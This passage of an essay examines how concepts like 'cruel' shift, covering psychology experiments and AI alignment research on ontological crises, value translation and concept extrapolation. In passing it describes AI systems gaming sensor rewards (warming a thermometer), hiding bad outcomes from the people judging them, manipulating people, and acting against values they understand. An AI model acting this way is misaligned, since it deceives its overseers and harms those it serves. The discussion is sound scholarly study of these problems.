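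Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the effect can reverse when people learn after each answer whether it was right. Fifty-one people judged colored dots as the share of blue ones fell from 50 to 10 percent. Without feedback, they called more of the doubtful dots blue, as Levari's students had, but with feedback they called fewer blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that without feedback people notice how seldom they are saying "blue" and compensate, while with feedback they notice that most of their mistakes now come from saying "blue" too often. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes had similar results, except that the category did not expand without feedback if people had done the task with feedback first.

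This kind of feedback requires someone to decide where blue ends. The experimenters did that here, but nobody has the authority to decide where cruelty ends. Still, the villagers do correct one another, and a court that overturned unjustified convictions would give local judges something like feedback. If kicking dogs became rare, judges might begin to convict people for teasing dogs if nobody reviewed their convictions, but might not if their convictions were regularly overturned. This is a guess, because Lyu and colleagues did not test moral judgments.

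Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), discuss range-frequency theory, another explanation that relies on contrast. According to this theory, people judge a thing by its position between the extremes they have seen and by its rank among the other things they have seen. When the worst proposals become rare, the itching-plant proposal ranks closer to the worst. Consistent with the theory, Levari reported in 2022 that the effect shrinks or disappears if the experimenter also makes the remaining cases of the rare category more extreme. Albrecht and Spektor add that it remains unclear whether people make lasting changes to their categories or only respond to the cases around them. They also point to studies in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's bodies but not of men's, so it may depend on what people have learned to expect in a particular area.

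Another experiment suggests that the change goes beyond how people use a label. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two replications with colors and a further task in which people judged how similar colors were without sorting them. When 90 percent of the colors came from one category, the perceived similarities changed too. If the same is true of moral cases, an ambiguous act may come to seem more like the bad ones. But how similar two acts seem can also depend on the occasion.

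For the villagers, it matters a good deal whether the change lasts. If a concept's boundary moves with the last few cases, its criteria may not have changed, because they may always have included a standard that varies with context. What counts as a ripe banana, for example, can depend on what else is on the shelf. Levari and colleagues think this is fine for bananas but wrong for crimes. A man on trial for teasing a dog could fairly complain if the court convicted him because his act seemed worse after a peaceful year in the village.

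### Planets and dinosaurs

Levari's students changed their judgments without being asked to. Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, instead gave people reasons to revise a concept and tested them later, without saying that the test was related to what they had read. People who know they are being tested on a lesson may give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

Landes and Reuter chose *planet* and *dinosaur* because many people's use of these concepts differs from the experts'. Astronomers no longer count Pluto as a planet, because it has not cleared its orbit of debris, and paleontologists count birds as dinosaurs, so dinosaurs are not extinct. Landes and Reuter recruited 730 people to read about one of these changes, either in a text of about 200 words or in a longer explanation with pictures. Those who came back did so between one and a half and 73 hours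 later, half of them within about five hours, for what looked like an unrelated survey from a different account. In that survey, the researchers hid the question of interest among four others. They compared 548 of these people with 361 who had read nothing.

| Task | After reading about Pluto | After reading about birds |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of four things are planets, or dinosaurs | Fewer people chose Pluto | More people chose a seagull |
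| Complete "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ..." | Fewer people wrote "a planet" | No significant change in how many wrote "extinct" |
| List three characteristics of Pluto, or of dinosaurs | Fewer people mentioned being a planet | No significant change in how many mentioned being extinct |

In the two open-ended tasks, the share of people who called Pluto a planet was about 20 percentage points lower among those who had read about Pluto. Landes and Reuter conclude that participants revised *planet* but not *dinosaur*. Readers of the text about birds could apparently give the experts' answer when shown a seagull, but the same things came to mind as before when they thought of dinosaurs.

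Landes and Reuter use the example of France to answer the objection that even the readers of the text about Pluto only acquired a new belief. France's longest land border is with Brazil, because French Guiana is part of France. A person can know this and still think of Paris and the flag when she hears "France". On the view of concepts that Landes and Reuter adopt, her concept consists of what comes to mind quickly and in any context. The open-ended tasks come closer to measuring this than the sorting task. The sorting task may instead have measured knowledge of science, or people may have acquired a second, technical sense of "dinosaur", as many have a botanical sense of "fruit" that includes tomatoes.

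Landes and Reuter questioned another 180 people to find out why the results for the two concepts differed. On a scale from -3 to 3, people rated Pluto's similarity to a typical planet at 0.45 on average, and an eagle's similarity to a typical dinosaur at -1.17. About half of those asked about Pluto already agreed that it is technically not a planet, but only 16 percent of those asked about eagles agreed that they are technically dinosaurs. So earlier exposure may have made *planet* easier to revise. It may also be easier to remove something from a concept than to add something to it, though the follow-up did not settle this. If it is easier, the villagers should expect more trouble extending "cruel" to neglect than they would have excluding something from it.

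The two cases also differ in the kind of revision the experts made. Astronomers changed their criteria for "planet" when they adopted a new definition in 2006. Paleontologists kept their criterion for dinosaurs, which is membership of a certain branch of the evolutionary tree, but corrected their classification when they discovered that birds belong to that branch. However, a person whose criteria for "dinosaur" were being huge, scaly and long dead would need new criteria to accept that a seagull is a dinosaur. None of the three tasks could show which kind of revision a participant had made. Landes and Reuter could have asked whether people who called Pluto a planet in 1990 were mistaken, or were right by the definition of the time.

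### The same experiment with a thick concept

*Planet* and *dinosaur* are descriptive concepts, so they had no evaluative content to keep or lose in the experiment. Landes and Reuter did not test evaluative concepts, though they mention *vandal* as an example.

An experiment on the word *cruel* would need a case that people are unsure about, such as keeping a goldfish alone in a small bowl. One group could read evidence that the fish suffers, in a text that doesn't use the word. A second could read only that many people now call the practice cruel, a third could read both texts, and a fourth neither. A few weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, some people from each group would say which of several practices are cruel. Others would rate how bad it is to keep a goldfish this way, in a question that doesn't use the word.

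If people who had read only about the word later rated the practice as worse, the condemnation would have followed the word, as Stevenson expected. If only the evidence of suffering made the ratings worse, people would be judging the practice on its merits. If people came to call the practice cruel but thought it no worse than before, the concept would have been extended to a new case without its usual condemnation.

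The experimenters would also have to check whether the word had lost some of its force. They could ask people what they think of a man described only as cruel, or use the contradiction ratings from the cancellation experiments to see whether it had become easier to call something cruel and then take back the criticism. If the ratings changed only among people who had learned to apply the word to goldfish bowls, that would be evidence that widening a concept can weaken its value. A single text is unlikely to have such a large effect, so the experiment might have to run for months.

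As with Pluto, the experimenters could ask participants whether people who used to deny that the bowl was cruel were mistaken. But participants could misidentify the kind of revision they had made, as people who accept a persuasive definition often do.

Choosing the text would be harder than it was for Pluto. Landes and Reuter think it would be unethical to use their authority to spread concepts that do not serve participants' own interest in understanding the world. They could rely on astronomers and paleontologists to say which concepts do, but no comparable group of experts can say what is cruel. The experimenters could use accurate evidence about goldfish and explain the study's purpose afterwards, but some participants might by then have formed a new moral opinion only because a text told them how other people use a word.

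## Artificial agents whose concepts change

An artificial agent that learns may replace the description of the world in which its designers wrote its goal. Designers have to plan for this, because they will need to know what the goal means under the new description. Early work on this problem dealt with goals in general, and later work also considered thick concepts.

### A goal written for the wrong model

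De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls such a change an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, which includes the states the world can be in and what each action does in each state. Its utility function assigns a number to every state, and the agent tries to reach states with high numbers. De Blanc imagines an agent whose ontology is based on classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states meet the goal.

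Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, not the readings. An agent rewarded for a thermometer reading might warm the thermometer instead of the room.

He proposes to translate the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. The utility function U is defined only on O₀, so he looks for a map φ that matches each new state to an old one, or to several old ones with different probabilities. The utility of a new state is then the utility of the old state it matches, or the probability-weighted average if it matches several.

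To choose φ, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new ones. The two maps are good if each model can simulate the other. When the agent translates a new state into the old model, works out there what an action would do, and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts directly. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings. As he describes it, the program looks for the maps that make this sum as small as possible:

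Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Tˣ gives the probability that action *x* leads from one state to another, and A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc tries this on an agent in a corridor. In the agent's model, the corridor has four squares. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

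The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. In the best of ten runs, it matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The middle square had no natural counterpart, so the program matched it to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with 0.496. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

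De Blanc considers only this goal, but his map can translate others too.

| Goal | Utilities of the four old squares | Utilities of the five new squares |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand on the second square from the left | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Get as far to the right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 |

With the second goal, the middle square now counts as half a success. That number only reflects how the program split the match, and nobody decided that the middle square was worth half as much as the second square. With the third goal, every step to the right used to be worth 1, but the steps into and out of the middle square are now worth 0.5 each.

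The maps are also a compromise. Say the agent is on the middle square, translates its position into the old model, moves right in that model and translates the result back. By de Blanc's figures, it would expect to reach the right end about half the time, but in the new model, moving right from the middle square always leads to the fourth square.

Even the first goal is ambiguous. In the old corridor, the right end was also the square three steps from the left end. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the utility function doesn't record which description mattered to the designers. De Blanc admits that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. His method chooses the right end because the sensor reading there is the same as before. That is the wrong choice if the designers wanted the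 agent to be three steps from a fire at the left end.

The agent is in much the same position as the villagers' grandchildren, who had a description of cruel acts and an instruction to condemn them. Both have a value attached to a description, but not the reasons for that value. A better way of matching the models might remove the oddities in the table, but it could not give the agent the designers' reasons.

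De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and would take too much computation for large models. His program also found several local optima, solutions that no small change would improve, so its answer can depend on where it starts.

### Ghosts, trees and the ether

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* raises a related difficulty for an AI system meant to help a person. People cannot directly observe most of what they care about. They infer that there are trees and other people, and that a smile is sincere. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People care about the real values of these variables, not their own estimates. People who hope that a missing friend is living happily want this to be true even if they never find out.

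A system therefore can't learn what people value just by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. People would rank a world low if its pictures showed mass graves, and the system might conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

A person's model of the world may be wrong. Wentworth asks what an artificial agent should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the agent adopts her model, it will make bad predictions, and if it uses a better one, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to ghosts. A value about trees is easier to keep, because trees share a pattern that makes it possible to learn about one tree by examining another. Even an alien with a very different model could discover that pattern.

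When the villagers learned that crabs feel pain, they could keep condemning needless pain because their new model of the world still included pain, just as it would still include trees but not ghosts. Their later decision to call neglect cruel raises a different problem. They had learned nothing new about dogs or hunger, so even a perfect translation between models of the world would not settle whether to widen the concept of cruelty.

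In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong uses *model splintering* for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, and *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept beyond that point. His example is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When they gave it up, some of the results they had reached with its help still held, but they had to find a new framework and extend the old results into it. The example is encouraging for factual concepts, but physicists could test the extended results by experiment, and no experiment could show that the villagers were right to extend "cruel" to neglect.

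*Natural Latents* (2025) makes part of the translation problem precise. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that a variable in an old theory will translate into a new one. Roughly, the variable must account for all the information that two parts of the world carry about each other, and it must be possible to work out the variable from either part alone. Suppose two people each toss the same bent coin thousands of times. The coin's bias explains why their results are similar, and either set of results is enough to estimate the bias closely. Any later theory that also explains the similarity will have to include the bias in some form.

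The guarantee assumes that the old theory made correct predictions about those parts of the world, and people still have to find out which of their words stand for such variables. *Pain* might, since an animal's behavior and its nerves may both show how much pain it is in. *Cruel* is much less likely to if cruel acts share no non-evaluative pattern. The theorem also covers translation but not motivation, so two agents who agree on exactly how much pain a crab is in may not both care about it.

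### Reasons behind preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use thick concepts to criticize the common practice among AI developers of representing what people want by fitting a utility function to their choices. *Preference* is a thin concept, since it conveys only that someone ranks one option above another. It is hard to predict how she would want her preferences to extend to new options without knowing her reasons, which often involve thick concepts such as *honest* or *helpful*.

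One could try to repair the utility function by making helpfulness one of its inputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is not enough, partly because a utility function assumes that people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. She may think that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either.

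They also argue that evaluative judgments do not reduce to observable features, because they require a series of inferences. To judge whether an act was helpful, we have to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the act furthered it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, we have to compare it with what is already known in its field.

This is a good objection to treating helpfulness like floor area, but it doesn't show that *helpful* can't be described in value-free terms. An outsider who saw no value in helpfulness could estimate someone's goals and check whether an act furthered them. She would find *cruel* harder to apply, because she would also have to know which purposes justify the pain. The argument therefore doesn't support the shapelessness thesis, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't need that thesis to criticize utility functions.

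They suggest modeling a decision in three stages. A person first *evaluates* the options by each relevant concept separately. She then *commensurates* the results, which means weighing them against each other as far as she can in that situation. This may leave some options unranked. Finally, she *decides*.

Some revisions have a clear place in this model. When the villagers begin to count neglect as cruel, they change how they evaluate acts for cruelty. If they later decide that cheap food matters more than avoiding cruelty, they change how they weigh the results. The descendants who admire cruelty are harder to place. They might give cruel acts a high score in the first stage, or give them a low score and count that low score in the acts' favor in the second. The model can represent either possibility, so it doesn't settle whether condemnation is part of the concept *cruel*.

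### Thick models of value

Many AI developers now also write down values in ordinary language. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that such text doesn't specify how different values are related. For example, a developer might tell a system to be helpful, and a student might then ask it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could conclude that helping means giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining only the ideas, because the instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness is related to learning or integrity. A language model may have learned a sensible view of how these values are related from other texts, but Edelman and colleagues point out that developers have no reliable way to check.

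Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent values in a structured form, including what justifies them and how they support one another. They take the word "thick" both from the debate about thick concepts and from Geertz's thick descriptions. Their proposal is a family of methods for recording more about values than a ranking or a slogan, not a theory of how evaluation and description are related in a concept such as *cruel*. They acknowledge that most of it is still theoretical.

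One of these methods, by Klingefjord and colleagues, relies heavily on thick words. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, for example whether it is kind, supportive or compassionate. If it asked for their position, they might just say "pro-life" or "pro-choice". People who disagree about abortion may agree on some of the criteria for choosing a response.

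Edelman and colleagues also want AI systems to distinguish a change of values that people would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation or outside pressure. They suggest that a new value may improve on an old one by correcting its errors or omissions. If two values conflict, as honesty and tact sometimes do, a broader value such as respect for the other person may explain when each should come first.

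The villagers could defend their wider concept of cruelty in this way, since their grandparents condemned deliberately inflicting pain but overlooked the pain of a forgotten dog. But the descendants who admire cruelty could use the same test to defend their own revision, by saying that their ancestors overlooked the strength that cruelty requires. Edelman and colleagues mention a stricter standard, on which people must justify norms to each other with reasons nobody could reasonably reject. That would give the victims of cruelty an objection, although someone would have to raise it on behalf of the crabs. Whether an objection is reasonable is also a moral question, so a record of reasons clarifies the dispute but does not decide it.

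### Whether machines need the parts separately

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) claims that anyone who wants to explicate thick concepts "naturally has to assume" that their evaluative and descriptive components can be disentangled. He says that Hare and Blackburn accept this assumption and that Putnam and Williams don't.

Programmers need a value-free definition of *cruel* if they want a machine to check which acts fit the definition and then attach condemnation to them. They could instead leave *cruel* undefined and specify some of its implications, for example that a cruel act harms somebody and that there is something to be said against it. The machine could then draw conclusions from the statement that an act was cruel. It could learn to recognize new cases from examples, though how well it did so would depend on whether the cases have a learnable pattern.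 Programmers could also use an analysis like Elstein and Hurka's, which has separate parts but leaves the good-making properties unspecified, so the machine would have to make evaluations of its own.

Stenseke connects disentangling with cognitivism. He argues that if moral terms can be disentangled and treated as true or false, a machine can reason with them as with any other statements in a formal language. The connection is doubtful, since McDowell is a cognitivist who rejects disentangling, and Hare and Blackburn are non-cognitivists who accept it.

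Stenseke also considers a skeptical argument that people's disagreements about moral words make a moral language undecidable. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The argument relies on an analogy with Rice's theorem, which says that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. But the theorem doesn't prevent a particular program from sorting acts into cruel and not cruel. Two programs might sort them differently, but that disagreement wouldn't show that the question is undecidable.

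### Extending "manipulation" to new cases

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) discusses how AI systems should extend human concepts to situations nobody has faced before. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. His main example is *manipulation*, a thick concept, although he doesn't use that term. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is less clear when emotional rhetoric is. New questions of this kind would constantly arise for a system that could predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser can.

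The system could not always ask people for the answer. Some cases might be too complicated for them to understand, and in others there might be no time to ask. The system might also know that people will say yes if it describes the case one way and no if it describes it another way. It would then have to decide which description is manipulative before it could ask.

Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. For example, people with the same moral practices might extend a concept differently to medical experiments on pigs. They can still care which extension an AI system chooses, because they want it to reason as they would on reflection. He suspects the same is true when science changes our model of the world. Whether an old concept still applies may depend partly on whether people are disposed to keep using it. If so, there may be no fact for de Blanc's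 program to discover about what some old goals mean in a new model.

He also suggests that mistakes about borderline cases often matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer is alive, but the features that make it a doubtful case may also make it less valuable. This is plausible for the computer pattern but not for every doubtful case. Before the villagers widened their concept, forgetting a dog was at best a doubtful case of cruelty because nobody meant to hurt it, but the dog suffered as much as a beaten one.

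An AI system's concepts need not match ours exactly. Carlsmith imagines a system guided by "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which might still behave honestly in all the cases that matter. He is more worried about manipulation, because the important cases are subtle and people will be talking to advanced systems while still trying to make them safe. One reader replied that people's ways of doing philosophy must often be wrong, given how much people disagree. If that is right, a system that reasons as we do could extend our concepts badly for the same reasons we do.

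### Understanding a concept and acting on it

Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to extend concepts as people would from the disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability, and thinks the disposition is the main challenge. A superintelligent system could know how we would extend our idea of manipulation and still manipulate us.

Williams's anthropologist, who can use a concept without sharing the values behind it, shows that people can also understand a concept without being motivated by it. In an AI system, a failure of understanding would look different from a failure of motivation. Suppose the villagers put a system in charge of a kennel after widening "cruel" to cover neglect. If it misunderstands the new concept, it will omit leaving dogs unfed when asked to list cruel acts. If it understands the concept but isn't motivated by it, it will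 list cruel acts correctly and still skip a feeding to save money. De Blanc's agent can't fail in this second way, because its utility function is by definition what it acts on.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that large language models understand moral concepts even without special training to behave well. On their theory, a concept consists of relations between signs and what they signify. The concept of fairness, for example, is linked to impartiality and to standards for judging behavior. A language model acquires many such links by learning to predict human writing. They conclude that models without this training to behave well are already aligned with human values "in concept".

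This is a reasonable hypothesis about understanding, but it would be misleading to call such a model aligned in the sense that matters to the villagers. Human writing includes the words of people who enjoy cruelty and of people who condemn it, and a model that has learned how both use the word could continue the speech of either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more limited proposal that language models may approximate the meanings of evaluative words, and that researchers could build this knowledge into more structured models of how people decide.

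Pock and colleagues offer a theory but no experiment. None of these works directly tests whether a language model keeps an evaluation when someone redefines a word, or when further training changes how the model represents it. Researchers could adapt the experiment about goldfish in small bowls by replacing the four groups of people with four copies of one model, which, unlike groups of people, would start out identical. Three copies would each train on the texts that one of the groups read, and the fourth, replacing the group that read nothing, would train on unrelated texts.

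The researchers would ask the copies the same questions they ask the people, but they would also need to observe what the copies do. For example, each copy could order supplies for a pet shop where small bowls are cheaper and nobody has mentioned cruelty. A copy that calls the bowls cruel and orders them anyway may have learned to use the word without becoming less willing to act cruelly. Or it might not have noticed that the concept applied, so the researchers should ask about the bowls again after it places the order.

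Researchers should separately test redefinitions given in a prompt, because these leave the model's trained weights unchanged. A model that follows a new definition for one conversation may be doing no more than a person who accepts a definition for the sake of argument.

Another copy could learn from texts that call brushing a dog cruel but give no reason. If it later rates brushing as worse than before, even when nobody uses the word, then calling a harmless act cruel was enough to make the copy condemn it. That result would count against teaching machines new moral judgments by redefining old words, because the method would work equally well for bad judgments.
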